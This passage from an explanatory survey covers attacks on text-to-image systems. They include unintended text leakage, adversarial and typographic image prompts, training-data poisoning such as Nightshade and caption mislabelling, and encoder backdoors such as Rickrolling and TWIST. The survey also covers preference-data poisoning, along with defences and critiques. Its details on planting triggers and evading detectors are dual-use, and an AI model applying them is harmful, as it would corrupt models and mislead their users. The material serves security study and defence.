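$$D(r,\bar I)=\text{sim}(r,\bar I)$$

A high direct score doesn't prove leakage. If the prompt already describes a beach, the picture will resemble the words "sea water" whatever the sign says. The normalized score subtracts what the template would produce anyway:

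$$N(r)=\text{sim}(r,\bar I)-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\text{sim}(r,\bar I_j)$$

The two comparison pictures $\bar I_1$ and $\bar I_2$ come from the same template, one with a made-up word in the blank and the other with neutral text. A positive result means the picture resembles the rendered text more than the comparison pictures do.

The third score checks the goal itself. A multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answers two questions about the hidden-text picture, such as whether it contains a dog. Each answer becomes a number $s_m$ between 0 and 1, and the goal score is their average:

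$$G=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{2}s_m$$

Li and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as leakage. Two of them also checked all 1,440 pictures from the four open models by hand. Their ratings confirmed 97.4% of the pictures that the automatic judge marked as leaking. The judge detected 82.1% of the leaks that the two raters found, so it is more likely to miss leakage than to report it falsely.

### Results for the six models

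Every model leaked. The second column shows the average share of the requested words that the text-recognition software found in the pictures.

| Model | Words written | Normalized score | Average goal score | Goals that leaked at least once in six requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | 55.6% | 0.078 | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.069 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.061 | 0.379 | 78.3% |
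| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.055 | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92.1% | 0.060 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 94.3% | 0.052 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The last column shows the most dramatic results, but it counts the best of six requests. A goal with a 30% chance of leaking on each request would appear there with probability $1-0.7^6$, or about 88%. The best of six matters to an attacker, but the average goal score better reflects what an ordinary user would experience, and it differs much more between models.

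The templates can't explain these results. When Li and colleagues applied the same questions to the comparison pictures, no goal score exceeded 0.5.

Nano Banana 2 ranks last by normalized score but second by average goal score. The goal score is more believable here because it correlated more strongly with the human ratings (0.81, against 0.61 for the normalized score). The normalized score depends on CLIP and varies with the wording of the rendered text.

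Poor text rendering doesn't explain the leakage either. In the commercial models' strongest cases, the key word appeared correctly in the lettering 92% of the time, so these models usually wrote the word and also drew the object. In the open models' strongest cases, the key word was correct 24% of the time, misspelled 43% of the time and missing 34% of the time. Sometimes the object seemed to replace the word.

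Objects, colours, scenes and lighting leaked easily, and exact numbers of objects leaked least often. Li and colleagues argue that inability to draw the goals doesn't explain this pattern, since the four open models succeeded about 97% of the time when the main prompt asked for them directly. But the direct success rate for exact numbers was only 80.6%, so limited ability probably explains part of why they leaked least often.

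### When drawing the words is reasonable

Some of this leakage is arguably reasonable. One template asks for a documentary shot with a subtitle, and one rendered text was "A drone soaring above a mountain landscape." Subtitles usually relate to what is on screen, so a human illustrator might well draw the drone. Leakage was also stronger in templates where the goal fitted naturally, which is where it is least surprising.

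Other cases are harder to defend. In one, a stadium scoreboard carries the message "Have the person wear a yellow safety helmet in the image." Few readers would expect a message on a scoreboard to change what somebody wears. The human raters judged only whether the goal appeared in the picture, so the study doesn't show how many of the leaks would surprise a user.

The weakness also affects security. Li and colleagues found that leakage can make prompt rewriting less effective at keeping forbidden content out of pictures.

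Cross-modal alignment is a poor explanation for the dog beside the sign, because the model linked the word "dog" to the right animal. It mistook the word's role in the request, and a closer match between text and image embeddings wouldn't by itself identify which words belong on the sign.

### The scene forms before the letters

An experiment on FLUX.2 dev gives some insight into how leakage happens. The model represents each token by 15,360 numbers, in three blocks of 5,120 taken from different layers of its language model. Li and colleagues set one block at a time to zero. Removing the last block lowered the share of correctly written words by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 and 9 for the other two. It also reduced the match between picture and prompt the most, which suggests that the model uses the same numbers for both the lettering and the scene.

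In half-finished pictures from 126 requests, the direct leakage score peaked at step 20 of the noise-removal process, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30. The meaning of the words therefore affected the scene before the words were fully legible.

A few attention maps support this account. In two examples where a dog leaked into the scene, the tokens for the rendered text were linked to both the lettering and the area where the dog appeared. In an example without leakage, they had no such link beyond the lettering. FLUX.2 puts text and image tokens in one joint sequence, and nothing in that sequence restricts a quoted word to the sign.

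The repair uses this difference in timing. It hides the most influential parts of the rendered text's embeddings for the first 20 steps, then restores them so the model can finish the letters. In a test with 120 requests, leakage fell from 97.5% to 65.0%, and the share of correctly written words barely changed (76.4% before, 77.1% after).

Those requests all involved unsafe content, so there is no equivalent figure for a dog or a beach. On harmless prompts, Li and colleagues measured only the side effects:

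| Test on FLUX.2 dev | Words written, original | Words written, repaired | CLIPScore, original | CLIPScore, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIV100 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 0.371 | 0.372 |
| CVTG100, often several texts per picture | 93.7% | 86.7% | 0.348 | 0.340 |

The share of missing words more than tripled in the first test and about doubled in the second. That is a serious drawback for someone who wants a poster, especially as nearly two-thirds of the unsafe requests still leaked. The repair also needs white-box access, so users of a hosted service can't apply it themselves. Still, the repair shows that a model can write a word while the word's meaning has less influence on the scene.

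### How an image adapter uses an uploaded picture

An image adapter lets a text-to-image model take a picture as a second prompt. A popular one, IP-Adapter, sends the uploaded picture through an existing image encoder, often CLIP's, and feeds the result into extra cross-attention layers. The appendix by Chen, Dong and Xie, in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, gives the combined output as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)+\lambda\,\text{Attention}(Q,K',V')$$

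K and V come from the text prompt, and K′ and V′ come from the uploaded picture. The weight λ sets how much influence the picture has, so a large λ makes the text prompt relatively weaker.

Words in the uploaded picture can affect the generated image, much as they affect CLIP's classifications. *Not Just Text* (2024) reported this for image generators that rely on CLIP. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) printed short instructions on photographs of faces, with harmless targets that included a hat and glasses, and used text prompts for something else, such as a faded-film look. They tested IP-Adapter with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 dev, as well as DALL-E 2 and two commercial systems from OpenAI and ByteDance.

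Cheng and colleagues found that the printed instructions could steer both the open and the commercial systems, but they measured the effect in images mainly with CLIPScore. If a model copied the word "hat" into its picture without drawing a hat, CLIPScore could still rise, because CLIP responds to writing. Hiding the lettering before scoring, as Li and colleagues did, would make the results easier to interpret.

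### An altered picture that looks harmless

Printed instructions are visible to the person who uploads the picture, but an attacker can also change an image's pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Suppose an attacker alters a painting of a cat so that the image encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a picture of a dog. A user downloads the altered copy, uploads it to an image service and asks for a castle in the same style. The painting still looks like a cat to the user, but the generator receives an embedding close to that of a dog picture and may put a dog in front of the castle.

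The altered painting and the picture of the dog form a collision, this time between two images. With x for the original painting, x′ for the altered copy and f for the encoder, the copy meets two conditions:

$$\max_k|x'_k-x_k|\le\frac{8}{255},\qquad f(x')\approx f(x_{\text{dog}})$$

The first condition limits the change in every colour value to about 3% of the full range. The second makes the altered painting and the dog image indistinguishable to the adapter, which receives only f's output. Any two images that collide in the encoder therefore also collide in the adapter.

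Chen and colleagues built their threat model around this innocent user. The attacker posts altered pictures online and never contacts the service. The attack requires a copy of the image encoder but no access to the generator. This is realistic because adapters often use encoders that anyone can download. Eight of the 12 model-adapter combinations in the study used the same CLIP-type encoder, ViT-H-14.

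The user may blame the service for the strange result, since both the prompt and the picture look normal. An altered text prompt would be less likely to mislead the user. Chen and colleagues found that existing attacks on prompts mostly produced obvious typing errors, invented words or visible hints at the target.

### A more faithful adapter is easier to mislead

Chen and colleagues tested 20 paintings with 50 text prompts each, for 1,000 pictures per setting. They used an unsafe picture as the target instead of a dog, and a detector to check whether unsafe content appeared. The figures below are the lowest and highest rates across five combinations of model and adapter:

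| Uploaded picture | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original painting | 0.1% to 0.7% | 3.6% to 7.0% |
| Altered painting | 1.1% to 21.7% | 77.0% to 95.8% |
| The target itself | 2.4% to 22.0% | 95.6% to 100% |

At the low weight, neither the altered painting nor the target itself had much effect in most models. The attack can't work much better than openly uploading the target would. An adapter that follows pictures more faithfully is therefore more useful to honest users but also easier to exploit.

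A low attack success rate doesn't prove that an encoder is sound. Another adapter, T2I-Adapter-Style, rarely reproduced the target, even when the researchers uploaded the target itself. But with the altered paintings, the CLIP similarity between its pictures and the original paintings fell from 0.74 to about 0.52. The adapter had received the wrong information but copied images too poorly to reproduce the target.

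Collisions can also be specific to one encoder. Some face-swapping adapters combine CLIP with a separate face-recognition model. On the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version, uploading a target face gave an identity-similarity score of 0.47. A different face altered to collide with the target in the face-recognition model scored 0.37. One altered to collide with it in CLIP scored 0.06, compared with 0.04 for ordinary faces.

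The main experiments assume that the altered picture reaches the service as a lossless PNG file. Websites often shrink and compress pictures, which can erase small changes to pixels, so success rates could be lower in practice.

### A stronger image encoder

A safety filter could in principle spot some of these pictures by comparing their embeddings with those of forbidden concepts. For several adapters, altering the uploaded paintings raised their average cosine similarity to the name of the forbidden concept from about 0.17 to 0.30. But the filter would pass a painting of a cat altered to have the embedding of a dog, because dogs are allowed.

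Even when a filter works, the user doesn't get the picture they asked for. The embedding lacks most of the information about the original painting, so later parts of the system can't recover it. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the CLIP image encoder with FARE, an encoder given extra training to keep its embeddings stable under small pixel changes. LEAF does much the same to keep text encoders stable under typing errors.

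The new encoder reduced the unsafe results and made the pictures more like the original paintings. Its protection depended less on λ than that of the other defences. However, its embeddings differ somewhat from those the adapter was trained on, which can make the adapter follow ordinary pictures less closely. FARE may also fail against kinds of alteration it wasn't trained on.

### Why a picture can outweigh a fixed prompt

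Some editing tools use a prompt fixed by the operator, such as "make the clothes black", and ask the user only for a photograph. Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, showed that the photograph can still steer the output when the prompt is fixed.

They focused on inpainting, in which a model redraws a marked area so that it fits the rest of the photograph. The model has to use the surrounding pixels, or the new sleeve wouldn't match the arm. A 512-by-512 colour picture has 786,432 numbers that an attacker can adjust, while the prompt stays the same. The attack searches for an input picture x that lowers

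$$J(x)=\left\|\left[g(x,m,y)-x_{\text{target}}\right]\odot m\right\|^2$$

Here g is the complete editing system, y is the fixed prompt and m marks the area to redraw. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only differences inside the marked area count. If the target is a photograph of a dog, a low value of J means the system draws something close to that dog, regardless of the prompt.

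Wang and colleagues tried this with unsafe pictures as targets on two versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Kandinsky, another open model. They had white-box access to all four. The average success rate according to two detectors was between 37% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of target.

A picture made for one prompt usually worked with others. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the original prompt and 57% to 62% of the time with four new ones. Transfer between models was less reliable. Pictures made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded 61% of the time on Kandinsky 2.2, but those made for Kandinsky 2.2 succeeded only 11% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor transfer between model designs limits the attack in practice.

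Wang and colleagues' algorithm also puts no limit on how much it may change the picture, so a user might notice that the picture looks strange and decide not to upload it. Chen and colleagues capped every colour change at 8/255, which makes it more plausible that an innocent user would upload their picture.

### Does this prove misalignment?

Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence of a "misalignment" between text and image. Their experiments show that a picture can override a prompt, but this could happen even if the two were perfectly aligned. An editing system must depend on the uploaded picture to be useful, so an attacker who can change the picture freely will have some control over the result. Similarly, if a system adds two numbers and an attacker controls only the first, they can get 10 when the second is 3 by choosing 7, which doesn't show that the numbers are misaligned.

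The paper also gives a mathematical argument, which treats the generator as a single cross-attention layer and solves for the input that would produce any desired output under a fixed prompt. The solution requires the inverse of $K=W_K\tau(y)$, where τ(y) is the text encoder's output. But K has one row per token and d columns, so it usually isn't square and has no ordinary inverse.

There is a more basic problem. The output of a cross-attention layer at any position is

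$$\sum_j w_jv_j,\qquad w_j>0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

where $v_j$ is the information from token j. The fixed prompt determines every $v_j$, and the picture can change only the weights. If the first entries of the tokens' vectors are 1, 2 and 4, the first entry of the output must lie between 1 and 4. No picture can make it 6. In this simplified model, the prompt restricts what the picture can do, which is the opposite of what the argument is meant to show.

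Real generators have more freedom because information about the picture also bypasses the attention layers, so the attack can succeed even though the derivation fails. Wang and colleagues mark the question about theoretical results as not applicable in their paper's checklist, so the experiments alone must support the claim.

Those experiments do not measure cross-modal alignment. A better test would compare editing systems that differ mainly in this alignment and check whether the better-aligned ones are harder to steer under the same limit on pixel changes.

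Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence of an alignment failure. The paintings they altered still looked harmless to people, but the CLIP embeddings had moved towards the name of a forbidden concept, so CLIP matched these images to text less accurately. The fault lies in the image encoder's response to tiny pixel changes, and a better text encoder wouldn't fix it.

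## Poisoned data and tampered encoders

An adversarial prompt exploits a weakness the model already has. An attacker can also change the model itself, either by poisoning its training data or by editing its weights. This may create a backdoor, which stays hidden until a prompt contains its trigger. If the trigger is an asterisk, for example, a user who types "a dog*" might get an image of a cat.

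Poisoning doesn't always involve a hidden trigger. It can also make a model draw cats for every prompt about dogs, which users would soon notice. And an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, by editing the file that holds the model's weights. The threat models differ in what the attacker controls:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
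| False pairs | Some pictures and their captions | The rest of the training data |
| Replaced web pictures | Pictures at addresses already listed in a dataset | The captions |
| Nightshade | Slightly altered pictures with correct captions | How the developer trains the model |
| Adversarial mislabelling | Slightly altered pictures | The captioning model that describes them |
| Tampered encoder | A component offered for download | The generator |
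| Poisoned preference data | Pairs of pictures submitted for rating | In the most realistic version, the ratings |

### Why captioned web pictures are an easy target

Conventional image classifiers learn from a fixed list of labels, which people have usually assigned or checked. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web pictures, far too many to check by hand. If someone posts a photograph of a cat with the caption "a dog in the park", contrastive training pulls the embeddings of the photograph and the caption together, just as it would for an accurate caption. An attacker can therefore directly change how the model links text and images. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a backdoor planted this way changes the arrangement of the embeddings, not just the model's final outputs.

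An attack can succeed with very few false pairs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained an open version of CLIP on 3 million captioned pictures. When three of the pairs were false, the model assigned the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible labels, to a chosen photograph 40% of the time. With 15 false pairs among 15 million, the attack worked 20% of the time. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate than clean ones on ordinary pictures.

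In contrastive training, the model can fit a false pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's. Only the first helps the attacker, because moving the caption's embedding doesn't make CLIP mislabel the picture. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired each photograph with varied captions about the same object, since training can move one picture's embedding more easily than every caption's.

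They also planted a backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard patch. After training on 300 patched pictures, or 0.01% of the data, the model gave other patched pictures the attacker's label about half the time. The encoder had learned to respond to the patch more than to the rest of the picture, so adding it to two ordinary photographs raised the cosine similarity of their embeddings from a typical value of about 0.1 to 0.78.

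These experiments tested image recognition, not image generation, and they targeted CLIP's image encoder. Carlini and Terzis report that the text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses, is vulnerable too.

An attacker may be able to poison a training set without writing any captions. Many training sets are lists of captions and web addresses, and developers download the pictures later. Someone who buys a lapsed web domain can put a new picture at an old address, where it will be paired with the caption already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) simulated this on a local copy of LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, replacing only pictures from domains that would cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, changed the label of the targeted picture 60% of the time.

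A provenance check can block this route. If the publisher of a dataset records a digital fingerprint of each picture, developers can reject any file that has changed since. The check would also reject pictures that a website has merely resized, and it can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the publisher recorded its fingerprint. Removing duplicates is a weaker defence. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that attackers can evade it by slightly changing the copies, without making the attack less effective.

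### Nightshade, an attack that artists can use

Generators also learn from captioned pictures, so poisoning can change them even when the text encoder is sound. Most things appear in only a small share of the data, which helps the attacker. If 1,000 of a million training pictures show dogs, an attacker could match that number by adding 1,000 false ones, only about 0.1% of the total.

Nightshade, a method that researchers at the University of Chicago published in 2024, corrupts what a text-to-image model draws for a particular word. Its developers first found that 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabelled pictures could do this for a word such as "dog". With Nightshade, they needed fewer than 100 for SDXL. A Nightshade picture might show a dog and have a matching caption, but small changes to its pixels make the model's image encoder produce the features of a cat. A model trained on enough of these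 pictures starts to draw cats when people ask for dogs.

The developers offer Nightshade to artists as protection against companies that train on their work without permission. An artist runs a picture through the program before posting it, and a company that then trains on the picture risks damaging its model. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) confirmed that once enough concepts are poisoned, a model can start to produce incoherent images in general, not only for those concepts. Many artists acting together could therefore have a much larger effect than one.

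*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside evidence that Nightshade works. The researchers used Nightshade to link six ordinary words or phrases to unrequested features, such as "fruit" to strawberries. After the poisoning, the linked feature appeared in 44% to 91% of SDXL's pictures, depending on the pair, and in 52% to 94% of those from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Before the poisoning, the rates were at most 27% for SDXL and 9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

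Artists can't count on results like these. The program has to choose the pixel changes using the image encoder of the model that will learn from the picture, and an artist posting a painting today can't know which encoder a company will use next year. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, 2025) expect such pictures to have little effect on other models. Later training may also undo the damage. In a separate experiment, Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew a particular public figure for prompts about a joker. The effect faded as they trained the model further on clean human preferences.

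Nightshade also doesn't stop a model from imitating a particular artist. At best it makes training on scraped pictures riskier, which may give companies a reason to ask for permission.

### Pictures that mislead the captioner

Developers now often discard web captions and have a multimodal language model write new ones. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image models and found that every model since DALL-E 3 with a documented captioning method used this approach. Recaptioning defeats plain mislabelling, because the captioner replaces the false caption with a correct one. But an attacker can still get false captions into the training data by misleading the captioner.

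An attacker can alter a photograph of a statue so that the captioner's image encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a cat. This is the same kind of collision that misled image adapters. The captioner then describes a cat, the developer stores that description with the statue photograph, and the generator learns to draw statues for the word "cat". Wu and colleagues call this adversarial mislabelling. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 16/255, or about 6% of the full range. Averaged over three open captioners, the attack worked on 72% of pictures from one collection and 91% from another.

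They then trained four image models on mislabelled pictures, with 25 target concepts in each case:

| Model | Training | Mislabelled pictures per concept | Pictures that fail to show the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch, about 500,000 pairs | 500 | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuning, 12,500 pairs | 125 | 95% |
| SDXL | Fine-tuning, 12,500 pairs | 125 | 94% |
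| FLUX | Fine-tuning, 12,500 pairs | 125 | 99% |

Although the counts per concept are small, the mislabelled pictures for 25 concepts together made up 2.5% of the data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 25% for the other three models. Using only 25 pictures per concept gave a success rate above 60% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but that would still be 5% of a fine-tuning set this size. An attacker would also have to post more pictures than the table shows, because Wu and colleagues trained only on those that had fooled the captioner. At success rates of 72% to 91%, getting 125 such pictures would take roughly 140 to 170 attempts, and the developer would have to download every picture posted.

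The last column counts every picture that a CLIP classifier doesn't assign to the right concept, even if it doesn't show what the attacker chose. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails this test about 9% of the time. But Wu and colleagues often saw what the attacker wanted, such as sunflowers for "cow".

Simple changes to a picture before captioning disrupted most of the attacks, until Wu and colleagues designed pictures that still fooled the captioner after those changes. DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean each picture, was a better defence, but it made the captions less accurate and would be expensive to run on millions of pictures. Keeping the captioner secret does not solve the problem either, since the attack also succeeded more than 73% of the time on commercial captioners from Google and Microsoft. A developer could run two unrelated captioners and discard pictures whose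 captions disagree, although an attacker might find alterations to a picture that fool both.

The captioner may contain a backdoor. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes one that lets an attacker choose a different false caption for each picture without retraining the captioner. If a developer used such a captioner to label training data, the attacker could mislabel pictures at will.

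### A text encoder that redirects one word

Many people download text encoders from the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular one on Civitai had 114,700 downloads. A tampered encoder can change what a word produces even if the victim's generator is intact, because the generator receives the prompt only as embeddings. If the encoder gives "dog" the embeddings of "cat", the generator will draw a cat.

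Struppek, who also studied look-alike letters, demonstrated a backdoor of this kind with two colleagues in 2023. Their method, Rickrolling, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder to give prompts containing the trigger the same embedding as the attacker's target and to keep the original embeddings for all other prompts. This is almost the reverse of homoglyph unlearning, which trains an encoder to ignore an unusual letter.

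TWIST edits the weights directly and needs no training data. It builds on research suggesting that some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table, in which an input pattern retrieves stored information. The edit adds a simple matrix to the weights W of a single layer:

$$W'=W+uv^{T},\qquad W'x=Wx+(v\cdot x)\,u$$

Here x is the layer's input for a word. The vector v determines which inputs the edit affects, and u determines the direction of the shift in the output. If v·x is 1 for "dog", the layer adds the full shift, which moves "dog" to where "cat" would be. If v·x is 0.01 for "bench", almost nothing changes. For "puppy", v·x might be 0.6, which adds more than half the shift, so it is hard to redirect one word without affecting related words.

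With "dog" as the trigger and "cat" as the target, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL drew cats 98% of the time. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the TWIST paper reports 100% in one comparison and 93% in another. The attack also worked 95% of the time on FLUX.1 when the researchers edited only T5, one of its two text encoders. T5 was not trained contrastively, so the weakness is not limited to contrastive encoders.

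TWIST succeeded only slightly more often than Rickrolling, averaging 91.0% compared with 90.4% on the same four pairs of objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The improvement of 78 percentage points in TWIST's abstract makes the advance look larger because it is measured against EvilEdit, which changes the generator and succeeded only 12.75% of the time. TWIST's clearer advantage is that it changes about 2.4 million parameters, compared with 123 million for Rickrolling.

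An ordinary quality test would probably miss the edit, since it raised the average FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 23.80 to 24.17. Customizing the model doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues added LoRAs (small downloadable modifications) that other users had made. The backdoor still worked 88% of the time with LoRAs unrelated to dogs and 64% of the time with those about dogs, one of which disabled it completely.

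The TWIST paper argues that existing backdoor detectors may also miss the edit, because they look for unusual attention patterns or for changes in the noise-removal process. It gives no test results to support this.

Comparing the download with a clean encoder is a more direct check. If the file is supposed to be CLIP's original encoder, a digital fingerprint will reveal any change. If the uploader says the encoder was modified, a mismatch is expected, but users can subtract the original weights from the new ones. With a TWIST edit, only one layer would differ, and every row of the difference would be a multiple of the same row. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many layers in more complicated ways. A careful attacker could hide the edit among other changes, so this check works best when users can also verify who made the encoder and how.

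### How a backdoor bends nearby meanings

A backdoor can also damage a model's responses to prompts that don't contain its trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used the Rickrolling attack to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce black-and-white photographs in response to a trigger. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the model produced a colour picture.

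To explain this, Chen and Zhu define the drift of a prompt x as the difference between its embeddings in the tampered and clean encoders:

$$D(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

Let t be the attacker's target, such as "a black and white photo", and let t + h be a prompt with a similar meaning, such as "a grayscale photo". If the difference h is small, then

$$D(t+h)\approx D(t)+Jh$$

Here J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how quickly the drift changes in each direction around the target. Backdoor training is meant to move triggered prompts towards the target while keeping clean prompts in place. Chen and Zhu argue that the target therefore barely moves, but the encoder has to distort the space around it to bring the triggered prompts closer. The Jacobian term then accounts for most of the drift, so prompts near the target can drift more than the target does.

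They also argue that the bending is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose the Jacobian multiplies differences by 0.5 in one direction and by zero in all others. A prompt at a distance of 0.4 in that direction would drift by 0.2, while one equally far away in another direction wouldn't drift. Styles may be especially vulnerable, because prompts about many subjects share the same direction for a style such as "black and white".

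This is an approximation rather than a proof. Prompts consist of separate words, so nobody can change one by an arbitrarily small amount, and Chen and Zhu didn't calculate the Jacobian itself. Instead, they compared each prompt a with n similar prompts, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and measured how much the drift varied for a given difference between the clean embeddings:

$$\text{sensitivity}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\|D(x_k)-D(a)\|}{\|f_{\text{clean}}(x_k)-f_{\text{clean}}(a)\|+\varepsilon}$$

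The constant ε prevents division by zero. This sensitivity was higher for prompts about black-and-white pictures than for neutral prompts, and two directions explained more of the variation in drift. Both results are consistent with the argument.

Their test for damage, called SEMAD, has two parts. The semantic drift score compares a prompt's embeddings in the two encoders:

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

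The other part compares the pictures. Each model generates a picture from the same prompt and starting noise, and a separate clean CLIP model scores both:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{bd}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}})$$

A negative value means that the backdoor made the picture match its prompt less well.

For the black-and-white backdoor, Chen and Zhu tested 120 related prompts, such as "a grayscale photo" of various subjects, and 120 neutral ones, all without the trigger. On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that made pictures blurry and 1.50 for one that produced dogs. With the black-and-white backdoor, CLIP similarity fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, for related prompts and barely changed for neutral ones. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

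The dog backdoor gave no significant difference (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still describe severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their figures offer little support for this. At the cutoff for the worst 5% of results, similarity fell by 0.0261 for related prompts and 0.0229 for neutral ones. At the 1% cutoff, neutral prompts did slightly worse. In this experiment, the evidence for damage without a trigger is therefore good for styles but weak for objects.

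The pattern did appear in other settings. Chen and Zhu imitated Nightshade's poisoning with 100 mislabelled pictures of pets, and prompts about cats again drifted more than unrelated prompts. They also tested a poisoned image classifier whose target was a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Other birds drifted slightly more than lorikeets, which is consistent with the Jacobian argument. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) likewise found that poisoning can spread to untargeted prompts about similar concepts.

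The drift seems to depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor. When Chen and Zhu changed only the encoder's embedding of a new trigger word, most black-and-white prompts still worked normally.

Earlier tests missed this damage because they averaged over general captions, very few of which ask for black-and-white pictures. Disabling the trigger may not repair the damage. Some defences edit the model so that the trigger has no more effect than an empty prompt, but this doesn't necessarily change how the encoder handles "a grayscale photo".

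Chen and Zhu suggest retraining the tampered encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts, though they didn't test this. Someone with a suitable clean encoder could use that instead, so retraining would mainly help people who want to keep other changes in the tampered version. SEMAD also needs a clean encoder. A user who doesn't know the attacker's target would have to test many groups of related prompts to find the damage.

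### Corrupted preference ratings

Developers increasingly use human preferences in the final stage of training. People choose the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, and the model learns to produce pictures like the ones they chose. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image models and found that all those with public technical reports since August 2025 used this method. Their attack, BadReward, corrupts the preference data.

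One common approach is to train a reward model to predict people's choices. For a prompt p, a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected picture $x_l$, training lowers

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)$$

where r is the reward and σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability. Suppose an attacker wants a model to draw strawberries whenever someone asks for fruit. The attacker submits a good picture of other fruit and a worse one, after altering the good picture so that the reward model's image encoder gives it an embedding like that of strawberries. People choose it because it looks better, and the reward model learns to favour strawberries.

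The generator then produces several pictures for each prompt. In GRPO, a widely used training method, each picture's reward counts relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four pictures contains strawberries and gets a reward of 0.9, while the others get 0.5, the strawberry picture's score is 1.73 and the others' scores are −0.58 each. Training then makes strawberries more likely, so they appear in more of the later groups and the effect grows. DPO, the other method that Duan and colleagues tested, learns from the preferred and rejected pictures without a separate reward model.

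They poisoned 2% of the preference data, alongside a clean set of about 44,900 pairs. Three automatic judges then looked for the unwanted feature, and a majority decided:

| Prompt and unwanted feature | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, strawberries | 9.4% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 6.3% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| Old people, glasses | 26.6% | 96.9% | 84.4% | 7.8% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
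| Cats, anime style | 3.9% | 82.8% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The attack largely failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw anime cats. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model so rarely drew flat, anime-style cats that GRPO had almost none to reward. DPO doesn't need the model to produce an example first, but it may still struggle to teach a style the model can barely draw.

BadReward requires considerable access, since the attacker must be able to submit pairs for rating and have white-box access to the relevant image encoder. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume access to the raters and have not verified it.

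Human review is unlikely to catch the altered pictures. In a small blind study of 120 pairs, three raters preferred the altered picture to the worse one 92% of the time and flagged only 0.8% of the altered pictures as suspicious. A safety filter on the finished model wouldn't help with strawberries either, because they are harmless.

Data filtering did little better. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors that looked for unusual embeddings or rewards. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of clean pairs, every detector found less than 7% of the poisoned ones. When they allowed 5%, the best detector found 23.8%, though it may have benefited from the clean and poisoned pictures coming from different image models. None of the six used records of who had submitted each pair. Such records could help a developer who finds one poisoned pair trace and remove others from the same contributor.

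## Whether better language understanding makes image models safer

Look-alike letters and misleading suffixes work because a text encoder interprets a prompt differently from a human reader. This suggests a hopeful argument:

1. Attacks on image models exploit misread prompts.
2. Stronger text encoders misread fewer prompts.
3. Image models with stronger encoders are therefore more secure.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that better language understanding creates no new weaknesses. That is doubtful, because better understanding may let a model carry out harmful requests that it would otherwise have misread.

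### What a better encoder can fix

Only some attacks on text-to-image models exploit poor language understanding. Others rely on altered uploads or tampered encoders, and a plainly worded request for a forbidden picture depends on the model reading the prompt correctly.

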